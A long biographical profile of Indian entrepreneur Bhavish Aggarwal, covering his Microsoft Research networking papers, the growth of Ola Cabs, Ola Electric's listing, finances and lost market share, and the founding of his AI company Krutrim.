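# Bhavish Aggarwal: from IIT Bombay and Microsoft Research to Ola and Krutrim

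## Education, Microsoft Research and the building of Ola Cabs

Bhavish Aggarwal (born 1985) is an Indian engineer and entrepreneur who leads three companies. The oldest is Ola Consumer, a ride-hailing business he co-founded, which was called Ola Cabs until August 2024. In 2017 he founded Ola Electric, which makes electric scooters and batteries. In 2023 he founded Krutrim, an AI company that set out to build language models, the text-predicting programs that underlie chatbots. All three companies have at some point been unicorns, private start-ups worth at least a billion US dollars. Indian companies report their accounts in crores of rupees (one crore is ten million) and by financial years that run from April to March, so FY23 means April 2022 to March 2023.

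Aggarwal grew up in a family of doctors in Ludhiana, Punjab, and received a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay in 2008. He interned at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore for part of 2007 and returned after graduating to work as an assistant researcher for two years. Short biographies, including IIT Bombay's *Mr. Bhavish Aggarwal* and the World Economic Forum's, credit him with two patents and three papers in international journals without naming them, though the work is easy to find. He belonged to a networking group under the researcher Venkat Padmanabhan, and all the work that carries his name is about making computer networks cheaper to run or easier to repair.

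### The research at Microsoft

The earliest paper, *NetPrints* (2009), by Aggarwal, Bhagwan and colleagues, describes a system for fixing faults in home networks. On a network that mostly works, the office VPN (the encrypted connection to an employer's network) may fail to connect, or an Xbox may be unable to host a game. The cause is often one setting in the router, the firewall or the PC, but nobody in the house knows which. Somebody else has probably fixed the same fault already, so the system passes on that fix without anyone having to search a forum for it.

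A small program on the home PC records roughly 2,600 settings from the router and the PC, and the user labels the application's run as good or bad. A central server collects these labelled snapshots from many households. For each application, it feeds them to C4.5, a standard machine-learning algorithm that builds a decision tree, in which each answer to a question about a setting leads either to another question or to a result of "good" or "bad". C4.5 starts with the setting that best separates working configurations from broken ones, as measured by how much it reduces the entropy of the labels, and repeats the choice within each branch.

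When a user reports a failure, the server follows that user's settings down the tree to a "bad" ending and looks for the set of changes with the lowest total weight that leads to a "good" one. If setting $i$ is changed with frequency $f_i$ across all users, changing it has a weight of $1/f_i$, and the weights of all the changes in a repair are added together. If people switch a firewall option a hundred times as often as they replace their router, replacing the router has a hundred times the weight, and the firewall option comes up first. This method misses some faults because the program can't read the setting that causes them, such as one inside a file-transfer program at the other end of the line. For those faults, the server keeps a second set of trees, which it builds from snapshots taken before and after successful repairs and looks up by the symptoms visible in the network traffic.

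The team listed 21 real faults from discussion boards, user surveys and their own experience, and reproduced eight of them across four applications, using seven routers. For the VPN program, a decision tree with seven branch points covered all seven routers and revealed a restriction on one of them that the researchers hadn't known about. In trials on four broadband lines, the server found the right router option to change and the program on the PC changed it automatically. The method also tolerated users' labeling mistakes, giving bad advice in no more than 1% of diagnoses when 13 to 17% of the labels were wrong, but the trees became unreliable when more than 20% were wrong.

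The weak point was the data, because Aggarwal and his co-authors had no large population of users and varied the settings themselves in the laboratory. They tried only five values for the maximum packet size, so the decision tree gave Xbox Live's requirement as above 1,300 bytes, when the true minimum is 1,365.

*EndRE* (Aggarwal, Akella and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to avoid sending the same data repeatedly between a company's data centre and its branch offices. Large companies tend to keep their servers in one data centre, and the links to their branch offices are expensive. Much of the data sent over these links has been sent before, for instance when a slide deck is sent again with one slide changed. Vendors already sold boxes that sit at each end of a link, store past traffic and replace repeats with short codes, but these boxes handle encrypted data badly and do not reduce traffic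 on the last wireless hop to a phone or laptop. *EndRE* moved this work to the server and the user's own machine, where software can remove the repeats before encryption.

A laptop cannot store as much old traffic as a dedicated box, but a small store for each pair of machines should still catch most of the repetition. An earlier study by members of the team had found that more than 75% of a box's savings came from repeats between the same two machines, and that 60 to 80% came from the most recent tenth of its stored traffic.

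The user's machine keeps only a running log of the last few megabytes that a given server sent it, and the server keeps track of what is in that log. Before sending a new block of data, the server picks sample positions in it, computes a short fingerprint of the 32 bytes starting at each, and looks for the same fingerprint among earlier ones. When it finds a match, it compares the old and new data byte by byte in both directions until they differ. It then replaces the repeated stretch with two numbers, its starting position in the log and its length, and the user's machine copies the stretch from its own memory.

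The main difficulty is choosing the sample positions quickly. Taking every 32nd byte requires almost no computation, but one inserted character shifts everything after it, so the old and new samples no longer line up. The usual remedy, Rabin fingerprinting, is slow because it computes a value at every byte. The team's alternative, SampleByte, scans the data, takes a sample whenever it meets one of eight chosen byte values, and then skips ahead. In tests it ran at 2.2 to 5.8 gigabits per second, against about 0.4 for the Rabin method, with similar savings except at the sparsest sampling.

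On 11 days of recorded traffic from ten corporate sites, EndRE with SampleByte cut the data sent by 26% on average. An emulated box with two gigabytes of memory cut it by 39%, and ordinary gzip compression by 13%. One small office raised EndRE's average by saving 47%, while the other nine sites saved between 16 and 27%. A week's pilot on 15 machines in the Bangalore lab saved 31%, which suggests that the results from recorded traffic were realistic.

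EndRE matches data but does not learn from it, except perhaps in its eight byte values, which the researchers chose by studying a sample of traffic. The next project, on phone batteries, did not involve learning either. *Stratus* (Agarwal, Chitnis and colleagues, 2010; the conference index spells Aggarwal with one "g") put a relay server in the cloud between the phone and the internet. The relay groups scattered transmissions so that the phone's radio can idle between them, compresses what it sends, and holds data back while the signal is poor. According to *Stratus*, grouping and compression together saved up to 50% of the energy used in web browsing, and grouping with better timing saved up to 35% for one streaming application. The evidence for these figures is thinner than EndRE's, because *Stratus* was a conference demonstration with only two pages in the proceedings.

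*Deja vu* (Bhagwan, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2011), published after Aggarwal had left, used machine learning again. The aim was to recognise network faults from their symptoms, using runs labelled only as successes or failures, not by type of fault. The software learns a decision tree that separates the two, removes the features that tree used, and learns a new tree for each group of failures against all the successful runs. Repeating this splits the failures into types. Microsoft's patent on the method, *Learning signatures for application problems using trace data*, gives a web browser example in which the first two rounds find only symptoms common to every failure. Later rounds separate a proxy error from a dead connection and from a failed address lookup. On test recordings from browsers and an email program, the method classified 95% of cases correctly, within 4.5 percentage points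 of a classifier given the fault types in advance.

Patent Leaderboard's *Bhavish Aggarwal* supports the figure of two patents. It lists two US grants, one for the EndRE design and one for the fault signatures, although the application for the second dates from April 2011, eight months after he left Microsoft. The figure of three papers is less exact. NetPrints, EndRE and the two-page Stratus make three by August 2010, which probably explains the count, but Deja vu is a fourth. All four were conference work rather than ordinary journal articles.

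It is harder to say how much of the work was his own. His name comes first on NetPrints and EndRE because both papers list their authors alphabetically. In *Embracing Networking Opportunities*, a feature for Microsoft Research, Knies describes Ranjita Bhagwan as the head of NetPrints and Aggarwal as one of two assistant researchers on it. Knies credits the compression project behind EndRE to Ramachandran Ramjee, a senior researcher. It was a good start for someone just out of university. About half of the work used machine learning, in the form of decision trees, and none of it involved neural networks or language processing, on which Krutrim would later depend.

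### How Ola Cabs began

Aggarwal left Microsoft in August 2010 and moved to Mumbai. His first venture, Olatrip.com, was a trip-planning business for the Delhi region, and it did not sell a single trip, according to a profile in Outlook Business. He traces the idea for a cab company to a bad taxi ride he had. He and Ankit Bhati, a friend from his year at IIT Bombay, dropped the trip-planning business and started arranging cars.

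Sources date Ola's founding to September 2010, December 2010 or January 2011, and each date probably marks a different event. IIT Bombay gives September 2010, when Aggarwal began working from home a month after resigning; that would be the start of the venture as Olatrip. Company profiles give 3 December 2010, which looks like the date the business was legally registered. The World Economic Forum gives January 2011, which fits the launch of the taxi service under the name Ola Cabs.

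Ola Cabs was an aggregator that matched passengers with independent drivers and took a share of the fare. Fares rose with demand. Passengers booked by telephone at first, and from June 2012 they could also use a mobile app. To get more cars on the road, the company arranged discounts with car makers and loans with lenders so that drivers could buy their own vehicles, and from 2015 it also leased cars to them through a subsidiary. It treated drivers as contractors, so it did not have an employer's legal obligations to them.

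A ride-hailing company has to attract passengers and drivers at the same time, because neither group will use an app without the other. Ola, like Uber, used investors' money to fund discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers, and later cut back. Drivers demonstrated outside Ola's Hyderabad office in December 2016 to demand clearer accounts of their pay, and complaints about shrinking bonuses grew through 2017. Critics of both companies also said that drivers did not receive the increase when fares rose.

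### The contest with Uber

Uber entered India in 2013. Ola had a head start and by its own figures held 60% of the market in 2014, with more than 150,000 bookings a day. In early 2015 it was reportedly still the largest operator, followed by another Indian start-up, TaxiForSure, with Uber in fourth place. In March 2015 Ola bought TaxiForSure for ₹1,237 crore, about $200 million. The purchase mostly served to remove a competitor and gain its drivers. Ola put TaxiForSure's cars on its own app within three months and had shut the service down by August 2016.

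The two remaining companies then copied each other closely. When Uber launched motorcycle taxis in March 2016, Ola launched its own within 24 hours. This quick launch led to legal trouble, because many Indian states did not allow motorcycle taxis. In March 2019 the transport department of Karnataka, Ola's home state, suspended the company's licence for six months because it was running bikes on a permit for four-wheeled cabs.

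Ola raised $3.84 billion over 25 funding rounds, according to Outlook Business, from backers that included the American fund Tiger Global, Sequoia's Indian arm and the Japanese group SoftBank. It became a unicorn within about four years. SoftBank also came to own part of Uber and did not want to pay for both sides of a price war. In China, Uber had already merged its business into its local rival Didi, and by April 2018 the Indian press was discussing whether the competition authority would let Ola and Uber do the same. Aggarwal refused to merge, but SoftBank remained a shareholder. He complained in public of "a very unfair playing field for Indian start-ups", although Ola had itself raised so much abroad.

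An unnamed source close to both Aggarwal and SoftBank told the magazine that nobody had expected Aggarwal to win against Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive. Ola kept its independence and led the market for some years, but "win" seems too strong a word, since its accumulated losses had reached ₹17,453 crore by FY21.

Ola spent part of the money on ventures outside its taxi business. It opened food-delivery and grocery services in 2015 and closed both in March 2016. In December 2017 it returned to food delivery by buying the Indian arm of Foodpanda, which it promised up to $200 million. It stopped deliveries in June 2019 and kept only the kitchens. Rumours of a rift between the founders followed the Foodpanda purchase, but the company denied them. Bhati left in 2020.

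### Expansion abroad and the retreat to India

With the home market split between two companies, Ola expanded abroad. It launched in Australia in January 2018, in New Zealand that September and in the United Kingdom in 2019. More than 25,000 drivers had signed up by the time it opened in London in February 2020. Weeks later the pandemic stopped most travel, and Ola's revenue fell by about 95%. In May 2020 Aggarwal wrote to staff to announce 1,400 job cuts (around 5,000 by some accounts).

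Ola made its first operating profit the following year, ₹90 crore in FY21, even though revenue shrank by 63%. The profit most likely came from stopping spending on growth. If so, it is weak evidence that Ola could make money at its former size. The company began expanding again in late 2021, when it opened an online car market in 30 cities and went back into groceries, this time promising very fast delivery from 200 small warehouses in nine cities.

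In April 2022 employees learned from an internal email that Aggarwal would step back from daily management to concentrate on electric vehicles and quick grocery delivery. By June Ola had closed its grocery service and its car marketplace, so electric vehicles were the only one of his two priorities that remained. Hemant Bakshi later became chief executive of the ride-hailing business but quit in 2024, and Aggarwal holds the title again.

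In 2024 the company also gave up most of its remaining wider ambitions in transport. In April it announced that it was leaving Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, with only a few days' notice to customers. It moved its computing to Krutrim's cloud in May, and in July it replaced Google Maps with its own mapping service, which built on a Pune firm it had bought in 2021. In August Ola Cabs became Ola Consumer, a name meant to cover a broader range of services. The accompanying plans included an automated grocery warehouse, Ola's fifth venture into food or groceries since 2015.

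Investors valued the company at $7.3 billion at its peak, but the valuation has since fallen. Aggarwal has acknowledged raising money at reduced valuations and says that valuation is "just a number" to him. For FY23 the company reported revenue of ₹2,799 crore and a loss of ₹772 crore, smaller than the previous year's. In late 2026 Ola Consumer is still a private company. It offers rides in more than 250 cities, all in India, and also runs a financial-services arm and a chain of delivery kitchens.

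## Ola Electric and his record as a manager

ANI Technologies, the company behind the ride-hailing service Ola Cabs, set up Ola Electric in 2017 to reduce the fuel use and emissions of its taxis. That May it started a trial in Nagpur, with its own charging stations and electric cabs, buses and rickshaws from other manufacturers. In April 2018 Ola announced a target of a million electric vehicles in its service by 2022. Ola never assembled that fleet, and Ola Electric turned to selling scooters to the public.

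Aggarwal took personal control of Ola Electric before it had a scooter to sell. Between December 2018 and January 2019 he bought 92.5% of it from ANI at a price that valued the whole company at ₹100,000, about $1,400. ANI kept 7.5% in return for the use of the Ola name. Six months later SoftBank invested $250 million at a valuation above $1 billion. The investors in Ola Cabs were left with a small share of a business their own company had started, although a pilot project with few assets may have been worth very little on paper in 2018.

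### The factory and the first scooters

In May 2020 Ola Electric bought Etergo, a crowdfunded scooter maker in Amsterdam, for €3.75 million in a distress sale. The first Ola scooter, the S1, was based on Etergo's design. That December the company announced a ₹2,400 crore factory in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, and described it as the largest two-wheeler plant in the world. It acquired 500 acres in January 2021, started building in late February and made its first scooter on 15 August. The often-repeated figure of eight months counts from the announcement, and the first scooter was made less than six months after construction began.

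Ola Electric took 500,000 bookings in the first month but delivered no scooters until December 2021, when 100 customers in Bengaluru and Chennai received theirs without some of the promised features. By January 2022 the plant was making nearly 1,000 scooters a day. It used robots for welding and painting and, under a policy announced in 2021, employed only women on the factory floor.

Safety problems soon followed. In March 2022 a scooter caught fire in Pune, and the company recalled 1,441 scooters from the same batch. A year later, after criticism of the fork that holds the front wheel, it offered owners of the S1 and S1 Pro a free replacement. Sales kept growing despite both episodes, and in 2023 Ola Electric led the Indian electric scooter market with a share of about 30%.

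In June 2022 Aggarwal previewed an electric saloon car, and in July he announced a $500 million battery research centre in Bengaluru. Ola Electric shelved the car in July 2024, just before investors valued the company in its IPO, to concentrate on scooters and motorcycles. The decision was probably right, because the company was still losing money on scooters.

### The stock market listing

Ola Electric sold shares to the public in August 2024 at ₹76 each. It raised ₹5,500 crore for itself, while existing investors, including Aggarwal, sold another 84.9 million shares. He still held about 30% of the company afterwards. In FY24, the last full year before the sale, revenue rose 90% to ₹5,009 crore, and the company lost ₹1,584 crore.

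The share price rose sharply in the first days of trading, and on 15 August Aggarwal unveiled the Roadster range of electric motorcycles. In a presentation that year, he called Ola Electric the world's largest maker of electric two-wheelers, with "excluding China" in small print. The five largest makers are all Chinese and together hold 72% of the world market.

### How Ola Electric lost its lead

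The company's position in India was real, but it did not last. The figures below come from Vahan, the government's vehicle registration database, as given in Autocar India's *TVS overtakes Ola in cumulative electric two-wheeler sales* and, for November, Prokerala's *Robust 2-wheeler sales continue in Nov* (2026).

| Period | Ola Electric registrations | Share of India's electric two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
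| 2024 | 429,187 | 35% |
| 2025 | 204,542 | 15% |
| 1 January to 24 August 2026 | 88,910 | about 7% |
| November 2026 | 8,771 | below 4% |

Ola Electric's market share fell partly because the market grew. Indians bought about 1.2 million electric two-wheelers in 2024 and are on course to buy nearly two million in 2026. If the company had kept selling as many as it did in 2024, its share would now be a little over 20%. The rest of the fall came from lower sales. In November it registered about a sixth of the 53,647 vehicles recorded in May 2024, its best month.

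Poor service is the most common explanation. Ola Electric sold scooters through its own stores and repaired them in its own workshops, so it had no independent dealers to help when hundreds of thousands of scooters needed attention. In September 2024 a customer angry about repairs to his new scooter set fire to a showroom. The next month the Central Consumer Protection Authority, a government regulator, sent the company a show-cause notice, which formally demanded that it explain why it should not face action over more than 10,000 complaints in a year about quality and after-sales service. Ola Electric replied that it had resolved 99.1% of the complaints.

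The timing fits this account. Ola Electric last topped the monthly sales chart in January 2025, three months after the notice. But competitors were also getting stronger, and the two causes are hard to separate. TVS Motor and Bajaj Auto are long-established motorcycle makers that already had dealers and mechanics across the country when they moved into electric scooters. TVS has led every month since April 2025. In August 2026 it also passed Ola Electric in total electric two-wheelers registered to date, with 1,127,873 against 1,117,031. Bajaj, the start-up Ather Energy and Hero MotoCorp were also ahead of Ola Electric for the year.

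Aggarwal's remedy is to hand sales over to dealers. Ola Electric stopped taking orders through its own stores on 1 November 2026 and expects to close most of them by December. It had 319 dealer-run stores in early November and wants 700 by March 2027. Dealers can earn a margin of up to 9%, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Ola Electric की नई स्ट्रैटेजी करेगी कमाल?* (2026), but some complain that their contracts give them few rights.

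Registrations fell from 12,192 in October to 8,771 in November, but the old stores stopped taking orders that month, so some of those sales may only be delayed. The company says that demand exceeds supply and that difficulty getting parts is limiting production. It expects to build about 25,000 vehicles in December. Registrations will be a better measure of demand than production, because vehicles leaving the factory first fill new dealers' showrooms, and production could rise for some months before anyone can tell whether more people are buying.

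### The latest accounts and the rights issue

In the quarter from July to September 2026, revenue fell 39% from a year earlier to ₹421 crore, while the net loss narrowed from ₹418 crore to ₹362 crore, according to IANS's *Ola Electric net loss stands at Rs 362 crore in Q2* (2026). The improvement came from items outside the day-to-day business, since the loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation grew from ₹203 crore to ₹218 crore.

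The loss for the previous quarter, April to June, was lower, at ₹336 crore, but only because a one-off, non-cash accounting reversal reduced it by ₹57 crore. Without the reversal, it would have been larger than the July to September loss.

Ola Electric's basic problem is that it sells too few vehicles to cover its operating expenses. In the September quarter it made a gross profit (revenue less the direct cost of what it sold) of ₹126 crore, or 30% of revenue, which is a respectable margin for a scooter maker. Operating expenses were ₹369 crore, nearly three times as much. The company delivered 34,667 vehicles in the quarter, or about 11,600 a month. The brokerage Kotak thinks it needs to sell 25,000 a month consistently to stop using up cash, according to EconoTimes' *Ola Electric Posts 39% Revenue Drop as Brokers Lower Targets* (2026).

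Closing the stores will cut costs, but Ola Electric will have to give dealers a margin. Goldman Sachs expects the switch to dealers to reduce gross margin by more than 6.5 percentage points, and savings on fixed costs to offset only part of this. Kotak is also worried about cash, which was flowing out at about ₹350 crore a quarter.

On 28 September 2026 the board therefore approved a rights issue of up to ₹1,000 crore. In a rights issue, a company offers new shares to its existing shareholders in proportion to what they already own, usually at a discount to the market price. Shareholders who don't buy their full allotment end up with a smaller percentage of the company. Ola Electric offered about 370 million shares, roughly 8% of its existing shares, so an investor with 10% who bought none would be left with about 9.3%.

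Ola Electric's rights issue was priced at ₹27 a share and ran from 22 to 30 October, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Ola Electric Rights Issue* (2026). The shares were partly paid, meaning buyers pay part of the price at once and the rest when the company asks for it. Investors had applied for all of them by 28 October, two days before the offer closed. Aggarwal took up his full entitlement with money he raised by pledging part of his existing stake. Business Standard's *Ola Electric's ₹1,000 cr rights issue fully subscribed as shares rally 23%* (2026) puts his direct holding at 26.5% and that of the whole promoter group (the Indian legal term for a company's founders and those connected with them) at 32.9%.

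That shows some confidence, though the discount helped. The market price had jumped 23% in two days to ₹36.66, well above the ₹27 offer but less than half of what the public paid in 2024. Two weeks later, Goldman set a target price of ₹22 and Kotak set one of ₹18. Once buyers have paid in full, the ₹1,000 crore will cover less than nine months of outflows at the present rate of ₹350 crore a quarter. Ola Electric had already raised ₹780 crore by selling shares to institutions, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Ola Electric Right Issue* (2026).

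### The case for making battery cells

Aggarwal's longer-term answer is for Ola Electric to make its own cells for the battery pack, one of the most expensive parts of an electric scooter. In 2024 the company was still buying its cells from LG Energy Solution of South Korea and CATL of China. It has since started making its own at a plant near the scooter factory.

The company first developed a cell that uses nickel, manganese and cobalt, and has now added one that uses lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which stores less energy per kilogram but needs no nickel or cobalt and generally lasts longer. In June 2026 the LFP cell, a cylinder 46 millimetres wide and 100 tall, became the first developed in India in that format to pass the national standards body's tests, according to ANI's *Ola Electric BIS Certified 46100 LFP Cell for EVs* (2026). It holds more than 170 watt-hours per kilogram. The company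 is aiming for a life of over 4,000 charges. In August it launched the S1Z, a mass-market scooter with these cells, from ₹79,999.

In November 2026 Aggarwal put the cost advantage of in-house cells at 20%. Industry executives replied, in Business Today's *Ola Electric expects 20% cost advantage from in house battery cells* (2026), that making cells in India remains structurally more expensive, because of conditions in the industry rather than any one factory's mistakes. Chinese producers work at a far larger scale, and their suppliers of materials and machinery are close by.

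The two claims do not necessarily conflict. A scooter maker that buys imported cells pays for the supplier's profit, freight and import duty, so it might save money by making its own even if its factory is less efficient than a Chinese one. Ola Electric could also receive up to ₹7,240 crore by 2031 from a government subsidy for advanced battery production, according to Free Press Journal's *Ola Electric Secures 5-Year ACC PLI Window*. If the 20% includes that money, Aggarwal and the executives could both be right.

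His figure also depends on production reaching its planned level, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Ola Electric Share* (2026), which gives the saving as up to 20% and names manufacturing yield as the main obstacle. Yield is the proportion of cells that are good enough to use. A plant pays for the materials and machine time in every cell it scraps, so a low yield can wipe out the whole saving.

Scale is the harder condition to meet. The government scheme allots Ola Electric 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of capacity. The largest S1Z battery holds 5.1 kilowatt-hours, so even 25,000 scooters a month, all with that battery, would use only about 1.5 GWh a year. At November's sales rate, the figure is closer to 0.5 GWh. The cell business needs other customers, which is presumably why Ola Electric entered the market for large batteries that store power for the grid. *EV manufacturer Ola Electric brings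 cell-to-pack vertical integration* (Colthorpe, 2026) describes a memorandum of understanding for 20 GWh, but such memoranda usually do not commit anyone to buy. The plan makes sense as engineering, but it depends on storage orders that are not yet firm and on a scooter business that has been shrinking for two years.

### How he treats staff

Aggarwal's management style drew public attention in October 2022, when several news outlets described a hostile workplace at Ola. They reported that he tore up presentations because page numbers were missing, swore at staff in Punjabi and made an employee run laps over a minor mistake. They also linked his temper to the departures of several senior executives, including the head of Ola's car marketplace, the group's finance chief and Ola Electric's head of marketing.

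The link is plausible but unproven. Ola had closed the car marketplace that June, which would be reason enough for its head to leave, and executives often leave start-ups that keep changing direction. The accounts of his behaviour are more specific, and his response did little to dispel them. He defended his manner as a personal style, saying that "passions and emotions run high and we are not on an easy journey", and added that he was not building a "me too" company, meaning one that copies others. He has also advocated very long working weeks.

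Aggarwal's impatience may have helped at first. Ola Electric had a scooter factory running within six months of breaking ground, which a more patient manager might not have achieved. But that kind of pressure suits a launch better than the routine work of stocking spare parts and answering complaints, where Ola Electric did worst. In June 2024, as complaints were building up, the company was reportedly planning to cut 400 to 500 jobs from a workforce that had numbered about 3,700 the previous autumn.

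In October 2025, police in Bengaluru opened a case against Aggarwal and other Ola Electric executives over the suicide of an employee, whose note alleged harassment at work and unpaid dues. The company denies the allegation, says the employee never reported any such problem, and has asked the Karnataka High Court to dismiss the case, arguing that the note is fabricated. A forensic examination reportedly found the note authentic, though this does not establish that its claims are true. The request for dismissal is the last reported step in court.

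## Why he took up AI, and his quarrel with LinkedIn

Aggarwal registered his AI company in April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ola Electric was then leading the scooter market and preparing to go public. The usual story is that he was responding to a slight from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*, Altman came to India and advised the country against trying to make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that run products like ChatGPT. The article says Indian entrepreneurs reacted angrily on social media, but only Aggarwal acted on it.

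### What Altman said, and when

Altman took a question at an Economic Times event in New Delhi on 7 June 2023. According to DailyAI, it came from Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless' competing* (2025) gives the fullest version of the question, which was whether three very clever Indian engineers with $10 million, not $100 million, could build something substantial in AI. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that they shouldn't try. He then said it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both things.

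So Altman's answer was about a tiny team with a small budget, and he would presumably have said the same to three engineers in California. Soon afterwards he complained on Twitter that people had taken the remark out of context. He still thought $10 million would not be enough, but said this was the wrong question to ask about Indian start-ups. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) reported that he had also said at the event that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", which hardly fits the view that he was warning India off.

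The remark resurfaced in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained a leading model for $5.6 million, a figure that others dispute. In Delhi that February, Altman said that staying at the frontier was still expensive, but that small models had become "doable", partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable*. A year later he called India "well positioned to lead in AI", according to Padmanabhan's *'India well positioned to lead and shape AI', says Sam Altman* (2026).

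Aggarwal gave his best-known reply in July 2024, thirteen months after the remark. In an interview with the news agency ANI, carried in India Tribune's *One day, we'll say 'tumse nah ho payega'*, he paraphrased Altman as telling India "tumse na ho payega", roughly "you won't manage it". He said Indians would one day go to the San Francisco Bay Area and say it back, but first had to make themselves capable. He admitted that the remark hurt and that ego was involved. He also called the remark "genuinely wrong" and said Altman and others in California had a "white man burden", a belief that they must save humanity.

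The remark cannot be why Aggarwal founded Krutrim, because the company was already registered. Inc42's *Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Incorporates New Company*, a report from June 2023, cites a government filing that dates the registration of Krutrim SI Designs to April. Paperli's *KRUTRIM SI DESIGNS PRIVATE LIMITED* (2025), a page of company-register data, gives the date as "04/05/2023". If the month comes first, that is 5 April, two months before Altman's visit. If the day comes first, it is 4 May, which is still before the visit. In *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?*, Sil writes that Aggarwal set up the company in the weeks and months after the remark, and that it became a unicorn almost exactly a year after the remark. Both dates are wrong, since the company was registered before the remark and reached its unicorn valuation less than eight months after it.

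Altman may still have influenced what the company became. "Si" is the chemical symbol for silicon, so the name suggests that Aggarwal was thinking about chips from the start. As late as October 2023, *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI startup raises $24 Mn debt from Matrix* (Manchanada, 2023) cited sources who said the new firm would help with Ola Electric's development and operations. By then Aggarwal was talking publicly about chips, cloud computing and AI models together. The models may have become the priority because of Altman, or because everybody in the industry was talking about ChatGPT. Either way, the insult made a better story for recruits and investors than a chip-design firm serving a scooter maker would have.

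### The unveiling and the first investors

Aggarwal presented Krutrim, whose name is Sanskrit for "artificial", at Ola's campus in Bengaluru on 15 December 2023. He showed a language model that could write in 10 Indian languages and follow the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. "It's uniquely Indian," he said, as quoted in Bangkok Post's *AI chatbots move beyond English*. He also promised data centres, servers and eventually supercomputers. Krutrim's selling point was its Indian data, yet Das (2023), in *Ola CEO unveils AI model Krutrim, but details sketchy*, pointed out that the company had released no technical documentation and had not made clear what data it was training the model on.

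Six weeks later, on 26 January 2024, India's Republic Day, Krutrim (2024) announced that it had raised $50 million in equity at a valuation of $1 billion. The announcement closed with "Jai Hind" ("victory to India"). Krutrim called itself India's first AI unicorn and the fastest Indian company to become one, less than ten months after it was registered.

The only investor it named was Matrix Partners India, a venture capital firm now called Z47. Matrix had already lent Krutrim about $24 million the previous October through convertible debentures, loans that can later turn into shares. Venture Intelligence's *Debt financing* also lists the family of Arun Sarin, and reports that the two provided about $74 million in total between July and October 2023. That equals the loan and the equity round combined, so most or all of the money had probably arrived before the public had seen a model.

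At a billion-dollar valuation, $50 million buys about 5% of a company, and the lead investor was an early backer of both Ola Cabs and Ola Electric. The valuation shows that an investor who knew Aggarwal well was willing to bet on him again, but it is much weaker evidence of the technology's quality. Krutrim also had more than seven times the budget in Anandan's question, so it was never really the sort of company that Altman had called hopeless.

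### His case for an Indian AI

Aggarwal argues for a version of what governments and companies now call sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and computers are under a country's own control. He made the argument most fully in the ANI interview of July 2024, and part of it was economic. He valued the world's computing industry at $20 trillion and India's IT services companies at $300 billion, which he called a 2% share (it is 1.5%). India had done well writing and maintaining software for foreign clients, but most of the industry's value went elsewhere. He thought AI was about to change the rules of the industry, so India should claim a larger share now.

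Another reason concerns language and culture. He said ChatGPT's answers about India come from the New York Times because so little Indian material is online. Krutrim had therefore hired people with doctorates in Sanskrit to direct its training towards original texts such as the Vedas and the Mahabharata, and was starting to do the same for other languages. He feared that India would be "culturally subsumed" without its own AI. He also wanted the next Instagram to come from India, because he thinks such platforms shape a country's values.

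BusinessWorld's *Indian data exploitation Ola CEO slams global data processing as techno colonialism* reports Aggarwal's claim that India stores only a tenth of the data it produces. He says the rest goes to data centres abroad, mostly owned by large technology companies, which turn it into AI and sell it back to Indians in dollars. He compared this to the East India Company, the British trading firm that came to rule much of India. The comparison is strained because copying data abroad, unlike shipping cotton to England, leaves the original where it was. But his complaint about who earns the money doesn't depend on the comparison.

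National pride is a theme in all of this. In the January 2024 announcement, Aggarwal linked Krutrim to "Viksit Bharat" (a developed India), the government's slogan for its long-term economic goals, and to India becoming "Vishwaguru", teacher to the world. He told ANI that his generation had to make India's ancient philosophies "cool again", and could do so only by building the future.

These arguments do not all support the same solution. The language gap was real, but foreign companies were working on it too. Altman said in Delhi that GPT-4 was already "pretty good" in the top 20 languages, and Google was developing a model for more than 100 Indian ones. A company that wanted better answers about the Mahabharata could also train an existing open model further on Indian texts, at a fraction of the cost of a new one. Keeping data in India requires data centres there, which other companies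 were also planning. Jio, part of Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group, had announced a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia in September 2023 to build AI infrastructure in the country.

Only the worry about dependence supports Aggarwal's full plan, in which one company would make the models, run the cloud and design the chips. Krutrim would still need another company to manufacture the chips. Aggarwal called the plan "a 10-20 year vision", but in the same interview he hoped for a model on the level of ChatGPT in about a year.

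### The dispute with LinkedIn

In May 2024 Aggarwal found a small example of the dependence he had in mind when he asked LinkedIn's AI tool about himself. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, his first employer. NDTV printed the answer, which described him as chief executive of Olacabs.com, "a position they have held since September 2010", and used "they" and "their" throughout.

Aggarwal posted a screenshot on LinkedIn and said he hoped what he called the "pronoun illness" would not reach India. He complained that many big-city schools were teaching it to children and that he now saw pronouns on CVs, according to ThePrint's *Ola CEO ditches Microsoft's Azure over 'woke pronouns'*. ThePrint discloses that he is an investor. LinkedIn removed the post under its community policies.

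On 9 May he wrote on X that LinkedIn's AI was imposing a political ideology on Indian users, and that it was hypocritical of the company to call his post unsafe. He argued that India needed its own technology and AI: "Else we'll just be pawns in others political objectives." He said LinkedIn then removed a second post, along with the whole thread, without notifying him (Business Today, *You deleted my post again!*, 2024). He promised "some actions tomorrow".

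In a long post on X on 11 May, Aggarwal wrote that LinkedIn had presumed Indians needed pronouns and could not criticise them, and that if it could treat him this way, an ordinary user stood no chance. He wanted Indian law to be the only "community guidelines" on a platform, and he wanted people to own the data they create. "No corporate person should be able to decide what will be banned," he wrote, as quoted in The Week's *Ola CEO shuns Microsoft says India needs its own tech platforms* (2024). He offered to help Indian developers build an alternative modelled on UPI, the shared system through which Indians send money between banks and payment apps.

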